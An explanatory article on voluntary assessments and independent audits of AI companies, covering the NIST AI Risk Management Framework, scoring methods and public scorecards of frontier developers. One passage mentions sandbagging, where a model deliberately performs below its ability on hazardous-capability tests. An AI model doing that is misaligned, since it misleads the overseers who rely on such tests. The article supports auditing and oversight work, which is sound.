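# Voluntary assessments of AI companies and independent audits

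## What is a voluntary assessment of an AI company, and what is an audit?

A voluntary assessment of an AI company is a systematic examination, not required by law, of its AI systems or practices against stated criteria. Some companies examine themselves and publish the results, and others invite an outsider to examine them. Researchers also score companies from public documents, whether or not the companies cooperate. In an independent audit, which is narrower, a qualified third party with access to non-public information checks what the company claims and does, and is free to report unfavorable findings.

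Interest in voluntary assessments and audits centers on frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Outsiders can see little of how these companies make and test their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, corporate accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. They also advocate auditing, and several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that examine AI models and would presumably do more of this work if auditing spread.

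### The vocabulary of checking

People who write about AI use half a dozen words for checking things, often loosely. To tell them apart, suppose a developer states that its chatbot refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that staff tested this before release.

An *evaluation* is a test of the system, such as sending a chatbot a few hundred dangerous requests and counting the refusals. *Verification* means checking a particular claim against evidence. For example, a verifier might check whether staff ran the test before release, whether they tested the version that customers got, and whether the published refusal rate matches the logs. Engineers also use the word in a more technical sense, in the phrase "verification and validation". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses that phrase for work that shows whether an AI system meets its design requirements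 and is good enough for its intended use. A chatbot might meet its requirements by refusing every request on its designers' list, but still help a user who makes a dangerous request in another language.

*Assessment* is a broad term that covers evaluation, verification, and things that testing a model cannot reveal, such as who in the company has the power to stop a release.

An *attestation* is a signed statement. In a commissioned attestation, a firm hired by the company states that the company's practices match a named framework. *Certification* is more formal. An outside body checks the company against a published standard and issues a certificate. Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how organizations manage their AI work. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company could still release a model that fails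 the refusal test. Certifiers can also seek *accreditation*, which is formal recognition by a separate body that an assessor is competent and impartial.

An *audit* is a methodical collection of evidence to judge how far a company meets stated criteria. Companies often run internal audits, so an audit is not necessarily independent. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more narrowly, as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. A review that uses only what a company has published does not meet this definition.

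They insist on access because published results rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened a bad finding or left it out. They think publishing more would not fully solve this, because much of the missing detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading the confidential records and publishing a conclusion. The confidence such a conclusion deserves (its assurance level) depends on the auditor's access, effort and methods.

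### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies also sort assessors by their relation to what they assess. A first-party assessor is the company itself, including staff from another department. A second party has an interest as a user, such as a hospital that tests a diagnostic model before buying it. A third party neither supplies the product nor uses it.

A third-party assessor is not necessarily independent of the company it assesses. Under the company-pays model, the company chooses and pays its assessor, who may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that independence needs protection. They want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit work. Current practice falls short of this. They report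 that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Two separate questions: choice and independence

Whether a company chose to be assessed is separate from whether the assessor is independent of the company. A voluntary assessment can still be rigorous, and a mandatory one isn't necessarily independent.

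California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires each of the largest frontier developers to write and publish a document on how it handles catastrophic risks. In banking, by contrast, government examiners do the evaluation. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has issued a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate how banks apply AI to credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other tasks. Banks mostly use AI rather than build it, but this is a clear example of an outside examination that a company cannot decline.

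| | The company examines itself | An independent outsider examines the company |
|---|---|---|
| **No law requires it** | A developer publishes its own account of how it follows a NIST framework | A developer opens its records to auditors of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose |
| **A law requires it** | A developer publishes the safety document that SB 53 demands | OCC examiners evaluate a bank's use of AI |

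Some real cases do not fit neatly into the four boxes. A commissioned attestation falls between the columns because the signatory is an outsider whom the company chose and paid. Payment alone does not determine the column, however. The OCC gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but its examiners' independence is protected because a bank can neither choose them nor negotiate the fee. Outside scorecards, in which researchers or campaigners compare several companies using mainly public information, are also hard to classify. They count as voluntary because no law requires them, yet the company may never have agreed to take part. It chooses only what to publish and whether to answer the scorers' questions.

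If a legislature requires AI companies to report on themselves, it will get more reports, and perhaps fuller ones, but no independent check on whether they are true.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Every assessment needs criteria, and the best-known government source of them in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed it through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

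NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It aims to help organizations manage such risks and build "trustworthy" systems, which NIST describes using seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. Its makers are open about it and accountable for it, and people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. NIST wrote the framework for organizations of all sizes in all sectors, whether they develop AI or only use it. A frontier developer and a clinic with one scheduling tool therefore work from the same text, which largely explains why its wording is so general.

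The practical part of the framework is its Core, a list of outcomes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the list into four functions, which it then divides into categories and subcategories.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture for handling AI risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
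| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides how to treat the risks and whether to go ahead, and plans for incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The Govern function applies to the whole organization, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to put governance in place, then map, then measure or manage, and to repeat the process as systems change. After mapping, an organization should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system.

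The subcategories are short, and most describe something an organization has in place or has written down. Map 1.5 reads, in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. To meet Map 1.5, a chatbot developer would have to decide how much risk of, for instance, dangerous medical advice it will accept, and write the decision down. NIST supplies no figure. It tells organizations to follow any tolerance that law or sector rules already set, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves.

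Measure 2.6 calls on the organization to demonstrate that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. If two developers' models carry the same remaining risk, the developer with the laxer tolerance can meet that part of the measure while the stricter one fails it. Readers therefore learn little from an assessor's report that a company "meets Measure 2.6" unless the report also includes the tolerance.

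The Core makes outside assessors optional. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve in-house experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a company can satisfy the measure with its own staff from another team. NIST recommends independent review, noting that it can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but does not require it.

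The AI RMF has no pass mark and no certificate. NIST states that the actions in the Core are not a checklist, and it lets organizations choose which subcategories to use. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, warns its customers that NIST doesn't certify organizations or products against the framework, and that anyone who advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" means a private training course. NIST also doesn't appoint assessors. A company that announces its "alignment" with the framework is making its own claim or repeating one made by a firm it hired.

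The framework can still gain legal weight when state laws and procurement contracts refer to it, as Modulos points out. One example it gives is a Texas law, HB 149, under which alignment with the framework helps a company defend itself. Companies therefore have an incentive to claim alignment, even though NIST does not check the claims.

NIST acknowledged in its 2023 framework that experts lack consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. It listed evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, among its future activities.

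Two companion documents make the Core more concrete. The Playbook, which NIST keeps online, suggests practical actions for achieving the Core's outcomes. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and users can choose the suggestions that suit them. A *profile* adapts the framework to one kind of system or use. The main one for AI developers is the Generative AI Profile of July 26, 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Generative AI* (2023) records that a presidential executive order assigned the profile to NIST, which drew on the work of a public working group and responses to a request for information. The profile describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and proposes actions against them. Organizations again choose among these actions according to their own goals and priorities.

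### Where the framework stands in late 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, partly for political reasons. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One of the 19 categories, Govern 3, explicitly covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the counts in the table above may change.

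On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2023 framework for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". Under NIST's numbering rule, a new first digit means a major revision, although the draft's graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The 2023 text remains the latest final version until NIST finalizes version 2.0.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is also the heading of NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). Usage elsewhere in the federal government suggests that the term isn't limited to superhuman systems, since the OCC applies it to the software that banks use for routine customer service.

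Newer profiles are at an earlier stage. On April 7, 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, meant to guide infrastructure operators as they adopt AI. A concept note outlines what a profile might contain, so assessors have no profile to apply yet. Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles* explains that NIST released a preliminary draft of the "Cyber AI Profile" on December 16, 2025, with comments open until January 30, 2026, and that the profile belongs to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, though it is easily mistaken for an AI RMF profile. A company that reports against it answers questions about security, which is only part of what the AI RMF covers.

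The AI RMF does not supply shared tests, but another NIST project may. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began with more than 280 organizations, the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One is drafting material for standards on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Another is preparing templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests. If developers adopt the templates, an assessor could at least compare two companies' records item by item.

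### Other government yardsticks

Assessors often use two other texts from 2023 as criteria. In July, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as security testing before release and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). In October, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI systems.

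Government standards are not always public. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Researchers outside government therefore cannot score companies against its criteria.

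## How is a government framework turned into an assessment of one company?

The NIST AI RMF is public, but it has no scoring system. An assessor must first decide what to examine at a company, which criteria to apply, what evidence to accept and how to turn that evidence into a result. Two careful assessors could choose differently and rank the same companies in opposite orders.

No public program seems to score individual companies by name against the whole framework. Some companies describe how they use it. Workday, which sells finance and human resources software, says in *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* that its staff matched the company's existing controls to NIST's categories and subcategories and looked for areas to refine, but it gives no scores. An index of AI vendors from EFROS includes the AI RMF as only one of several items, along with others such as an ISO/IEC 42001 attestation.

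The closest thing to company-by-company results is a UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes briefly. The researchers compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. They found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for stronger documentation and controls, including after release. The practices probably come from Berkeley's own 2023 profile of the AI RMF.

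In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) turned the framework into a *maturity model*, a scale that runs from rudimentary to advanced practice. They point out that NIST doesn't explain how to judge an organization's progress toward the outcomes it recommends, so investors and consumers have little basis for judging that progress. Their model and the Berkeley profile give detailed answers to many of the design questions below.

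### What to assess

An assessor can examine a model, a product that uses the model, or a whole company. The Berkeley team started with models. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) applied the team's profile to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. A model has a release date, so an assessor can ask which tests its developer ran before then. But the assessment goes out of date quickly because developers often replace their models.

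Assessing a product makes more sense when the danger depends on what the model is connected to. A model that drafts emails may be harmless until someone lets it send them. In February 2026 Berkeley researchers published a separate profile for AI agents, which act with considerable autonomy. They concluded that model-centered approaches cannot adequately address the risks of agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for designing custom tests of AI systems. The method could help an assessor with the Measure function, but not with questions about how the company is run.

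For those, the assessor has to look at the whole company. Dotan and colleagues offer two ways to do it. The evaluator can score every AI system separately and combine the results, or score the organization as a whole, using questions that suit the stage its most advanced system has reached. Scoring the organization as a whole is quicker and cheaper. Scoring each system takes longer, and the combined result can hide a low score. If a company has nine office tools that each score 80 and one frontier model that scores 20, the average is 74, so an assessor should report the frontier model's score separately.

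Some assessors examine only a company's written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the documents in which twelve developers describe how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Policies are easy to obtain and compare. A high score shows that a company has made good promises, but an assessor needs other evidence to tell whether it keeps them.

### From outcomes to criteria

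*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes NIST's framework as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", so the assessor has to work out what each outcome would look like in practice. For example, Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand their responsibility to do so. An assessor could ask who can switch the model off at night and when staff last practiced doing so, and the company should be able to name the person and give the date.

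Dotan and colleagues rewrote the entire framework in this spirit. Their questionnaire has 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, that together cover all the subcategories. Each statement describes something a company does. For Measure 2.11, on fairness, the evaluator considers whether the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its systems. They avoided statements such as "Our AI systems are fair", which are too general to check. They also sorted the statements by stage of development, so that an evaluator does not mark a company down for failing to monitor a product it has not yet released.

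Dotan and colleagues were wary of assuming that every company improves in the same order. Microsoft's maturity model, for instance, puts support from senior management at the last stage, but in small firms the founder often starts the work. Dotan's team adds that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they define good governance, which was one reason to build on a government framework.

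The Berkeley team covered less of the framework and made stronger demands. Its profile gives guidance for all four functions but lists nine steps as the minimum for developers of general-purpose models.

| What the developer should do | NIST subcategories |
|---|---|
| Go through the other steps before each major decision to proceed | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that it is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
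| Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 |
| Work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Have red teams attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks, even those that nobody can measure yet | Measure 1.1, 3.2 |
| Use controls throughout the model's life, such as gradual scale-up and independent audits | Manage 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 |
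| Report the risks to users, regulators and others | Govern 4.2 |

These nine steps draw on only 11 of the framework's 72 subcategories, so a developer could complete them all and still neglect much of the rest. But some are stricter than NIST's versions. A developer with even a reckless risk tolerance would technically satisfy NIST's Map 1.5, while the Berkeley version requires a threshold that prevents unacceptable risks. That criterion is better for safety but harder to apply, because the assessor has to judge which risks are unacceptable.

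An assessor of a frontier developer will probably need some criteria from outside the AI RMF. Most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and suit narrower systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), expanded the guidance on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test for hazardous capabilities. A company that ran every test but overlooked this possibility could badly underestimate its model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has 65 criteria that adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

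An assessor could instead use NIST's Generative AI Profile, which suggests more than 200 actions across twelve areas of risk. The actions are optional, so a company that skips one has not necessarily departed from the profile. An assessor who treats the full list as requirements should explain that this was the assessor's own decision.

### What counts as evidence

Dotan and colleagues cite research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported making AI ethics commitments, employing people to work on AI ethics or promoting ideas on the subject. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. An assessor who accepted a statement of principles as evidence of practice would rate many of these companies much too highly.

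The Berkeley team used only public information in its 2023 test, so it needed nobody's permission and readers can check its sources. But the team could not see what the four developers had done privately. It also applied the steps retrospectively and from outside, whereas the profile is meant for developers to use while they build a model. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged both limits and gave a rating of "Unclear" where they found too little information to judge.

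An assessor with the company's cooperation can read internal records and interview staff. Dotan and colleagues accept company documents and an evaluator's first-hand experience of the company as evidence. They ask evaluators to describe the evidence for each score so that others can judge it. Interviews matter most at firms that write little down. One startup told the researchers it worried that its lack of written company-wide policies would overshadow its actual work on AI ethics.

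Large companies often have the opposite problem. They have plenty of documents, but these may have little effect on anyone's work. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model scored generated answers about using the AI RMF. The model was instructed not to reward polish, length, confidence, generic fluency in the framework or governance documents by themselves. The experiment did not assess companies, but the same instructions would help human assessors with this problem.

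The assessor also needs a cutoff date for evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, set a June 3 cutoff for its summer 2026 ranking of developers, eWeek reports. Without a common date, the company an assessor examines last can get credit for recent improvements, while improvements its rivals made at the same time don't count.

### Scoring each criterion

The simplest score is yes or no. Assessors are more likely to agree on it, but a company that has half-finished a task gets the same mark as one that has never started. The Berkeley team rated the fulfillment of each step high, medium or low, apart from the unclear cases. Dotan and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 5, which they build from three judgments:

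- *Coverage* is how many of the relevant activities the company carries out.
- *Robustness* is how well it carries them out. The evaluator considers whether the work is regular and systematic, whether trained people with enough resources do it, whether it adapts to change, and whether senior management and the core business units are involved. The researchers drew these ideals from tiers that NIST had published for cybersecurity and privacy.
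- *Input diversity* is how wide a range of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to the work.

Each judgment is low, medium or high, worth 1, 2 or 3 points. A total of 9 points gives a score of 5, and 8 points gives a 4. Companies with 6 or 7 points score 3, those with 4 or 5 points score 2, and the minimum of 3 points gives a 1.

Suppose a well-funded team tests a chatbot every month under a company-wide policy, and managers from every department act on the results. The team looks for bias and security flaws but not privacy leaks, and it consults nobody outside the company. One evaluator might rate this high on robustness, medium on coverage and low on input diversity, for 6 points and a score of 3. Another might also rate coverage high, and rate input diversity medium because the company hears from every department, for 8 points and a score of 4.

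Dotan and colleagues predict that their current guidelines will lead to "vast variations" between evaluators. They regard some subjectivity as unavoidable and even useful, provided that evaluators explain themselves. Such variation is probably fine when a company wants advice, but it is a more serious problem when an outsider publishes the scores and customers act on them. At a minimum, two people should then score each criterion separately and disclose how often they differed.

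The scale also measures the quality of a company's work, not the safety of its product. A company can earn a 5 for testing its chatbot for bias even if the tests show that the chatbot is very biased.

### Weighting the scores

Many readers want a single number, so assessors often combine the scores. The result can depend heavily on how they combine them, as this invented example shows. Company A has impressive policies but does little testing. Company B has mediocre policies and tests its systems fairly well. Both are scored out of 100 on NIST's four functions.

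| | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Average, equal weights | Average, Measure counted twice | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Company B | 50 | 55 | 70 | 61 | 59 | 61.2 | 50 |

With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 59. If the assessor counts Measure twice, A's score becomes (90 + 70 + 30 + 30 + 50) ÷ 5 = 54 and B's becomes 306 ÷ 5 = 61.2, so B leads even though neither company has changed. The companies tie when Measure counts only 1.1 times as much as each of the other functions, and B leads at any higher weight.

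Equal weighting is also a choice, and an assessor can apply it to the four functions or to the 72 subcategories. Weighting the subcategories equally gives Measure more weight, because it has the most subcategories. If each function score is the average of its subcategory scores, A then gets 59.4 and B gets 59.3.

It would be better to base the weights on how much each practice reduces harm, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices remains limited. Assessors therefore have to rely on general arguments. A company can't manage a risk properly without knowing how large it is, which is a reason to give Measure extra weight. But companies can game measurements, so the extra points might go to whichever company runs the most tests, even if the tests are poor.

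Another approach is to take the lowest score. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* does this with four components of its own, so that strength in one cannot make up for, say, unclear responsibility. Under this rule, B beats A 50 to 30. The rule suits safety work, where a single gap can cause an accident, but it gives a company no credit for improving anything except its weakest area.

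Dotan and colleagues average the statement scores within each function and can leave the result as four separate scores. They suggest that a company with strong Govern scores and weak scores elsewhere may be engaged in "ethics washing", with policies that it largely doesn't carry out. Company A's 90 on Govern and 30 on Measure are at least a reason to ask whether it is doing this, but a reader who saw only its average of 60 wouldn't know to ask. An assessor who does publish a total would do well to try several reasonable sets of weights first. If the order of two companies depends on the weights, as it does here, it is most honest to report a tie.

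### When the evidence is missing

Suppose an assessor checks a company against ten equally weighted criteria. The evidence shows that the company meets six and fails one, and there is no evidence either way on the other three.

If the assessor counts the three undocumented criteria as failures, the score is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the assessor leaves them out, it is 6 out of 7, or 86%. The true score is between 60%, if the company meets none of the three, and 90%, if it meets all of them, so 86% is close to the best case. It would be a fair estimate if the company did as well on the undocumented criteria as on the documented ones, but companies have a reason to publish their successes first.

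The two rules also create different incentives. Suppose the company removes the document that revealed its one failure. If the assessor leaves gaps out, the score rises from 86% to 100%, because all six remaining criteria are successes. If gaps count as failures, the score stays at 60%, so the company gains nothing by hiding the document. This is a good reason to use the stricter rule in public comparisons. However, that rule can give a careful but secretive company the same score as a careless one, and readers may take "not shown" to mean "not done".

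Companies that do not respond are a practical problem for assessors. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond to its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Dotan and colleagues tell evaluators to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that a company does not do something. An assessor who records that distinction can publish a range such as "60% to 90%, with three criteria undocumented", which is clumsier than a single score but accurate.

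An assessor can reasonably leave out criteria that don't apply to the company. EFROS's *Foundation Model Governance*, for example, excludes certain duties that fall on the hospitals, banks and law firms that use a general-purpose model, not on its developer. The assessor should have to give a reason for each exclusion. Otherwise, it will be easy to mark a criterion "not applicable" when the evidence for it is missing.

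### Corrections from the company

Before publication, the assessor can send the company its draft scores and the evidence for each. Outsiders overlook documents and misread technical terms, and the company's staff are most likely to notice these mistakes. The company may also supply some of the missing evidence. If the company in the last example proves that it meets two of the three undocumented criteria, its score under the strict rule rises from 60% to 80%.

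Brundage and colleagues describe the influence companies can have over outside work, so a factual check risks turning into a negotiation. A sensible procedure would be to give every company the same short deadline and change a score only in response to evidence. If a company only disagrees with a judgment, the assessor can print the company's reply beside the score. A public list of the changes would let readers see whether they all went in one direction.

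Even a fair procedure favors companies that take part. If one company replies to the draft and its score rises from 60% to 80%, a rival with identical practices that ignores the draft stays at 60%. The 20-point difference reflects only their willingness to reply, so readers need to know which companies did.

### Publishing and repeating the assessment

An assessor can publish a grade, a score for each function, or the full table of criteria with the reasons for every score. A grade reaches the most people, but as Dotan and colleagues observe, numbers alone give little information about what a company does or how it could improve. The full table is long. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve developers and 65 criteria, which makes 780 judgments. Few people will read them all, but the companies and their critics will read the ones that concern them, which is how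 errors are found. The Berkeley team also published a detailed rationale for each rating in its 2023 test.

Some evidence should stay private. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to publish much of their documentation, but accept that developers can leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. An assessor can also withhold such details, but should then mark which scores depend on evidence that readers cannot check.

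The last decision is when to repeat the assessment. A fixed date, such as every July, makes companies easy to compare and stops an assessor from choosing an awkward moment for one of them. But a company could release a major model in August and go almost a year without a fresh assessment. The first of the Berkeley steps suggests a different schedule, because it has developers go through the list before each major decision to proceed. An assessor could combine the two by assessing every company once a year and rechecking a company on the most important criteria whenever it releases a major model.

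Repeated assessments are most informative when the criteria stay the same, but in this field they rarely do. The Berkeley team revised its profile between its 2023 test and a later one on newer models, and NIST's draft of version 2.0 may change the underlying framework. Each assessment should therefore name the version it uses. When the criteria change, the assessor can score companies under both the old and new versions for a year, so that readers can tell whether a company has improved or the test has become easier.

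## What do scorecards built from public information show?

Three recent scorecards compare AI companies by name. One team scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House. Another scored the written safety policies of 12 developers, and a panel of experts graded nine developers on a wide range of practices. Only the first scorecard draws its standard from a government, and none uses the NIST AI RMF.

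### Promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments cover attacking models to find their weaknesses, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-generated content, reporting to the public, researching risks to society, and applying AI to major social problems. The White House did not define what would count as keeping a commitment or set up any monitoring.

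Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned each of 30 excerpts from the commitments into a yes-or-no indicator and scored 16 companies on them, for a total of 480 judgments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores its weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator; news reports and leaks did not count.

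Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people scoring at random would agree on about half, so the scores involve a good deal of judgment. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vaguely worded promises, such as the one to protect children. The team gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

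Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored best where disclosure served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

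The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points for model weight security, an average of 17%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, Google and Amazon met one, and the other 11 companies met none. One table in the paper gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

Some of these averages are poor measures of conduct because not every commitment suits every company. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and got the points automatically. On weight security, which averaged 17%, companies that largely don't develop models seem to have scored zero, even though the researchers concede that the commitment made little sense for them. Leaving those companies out would raise the average, but Meta,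 Cohere and Stability AI, which do build models, also scored zero.

### Twelve safety policies

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies that companies had published. This assessment, discussed earlier, used 65 criteria and made 780 judgments. The team did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management. They used their own criteria, taken from a 2025 proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. They expected low scores because the criteria draw on industries with decades of practice.

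Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One criterion is whether the company states its risk tolerance in each area. Meta scored 75% because it named specific catastrophes it must prevent, including widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

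The team weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, then gave the areas equal weight.

| Area | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. The policies were strongest on concrete procedures. Nine companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Amazon scored 74% on security measures, which its policy describes over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards.

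The twelve companies were weakest on dangers that nobody has yet clearly identified. None scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which bears on whether they would welcome independent audits.

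Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion. Low scores therefore can't be entirely due to the difficulty of the problem. The 51% is probably an underestimate, because it includes a score of 28% for analyzing risks, which OpenAI achieved by itself. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% on one criterion in that area where OpenAI got 10%, so combining their policies should give more than 28%.

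The team scored whether a policy contains a promise, not how good the promise is. A company could earn credit for a danger threshold set so high that no model would reach it in time. The team also discloses a conflict of interest: SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. The ranking is partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the team had scored.

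The ranking also leaves out companies that published no policy. Mistral made the promise in Seoul but had not published one, so it has no score, while Cohere did publish one and came last. A reader who saw only the ranking might wrongly conclude that Cohere had done worse than Mistral.

### Nine developers before a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The summer edition, from July 2026, uses 37 indicators in six domains. It was the latest edition on the institute's website at the start of December. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent the companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Five companies replied, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

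Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the domains in their area of expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It used its own standard, and gave the panel summaries of relevant laws and codes, including the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53, only as background.

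| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
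| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

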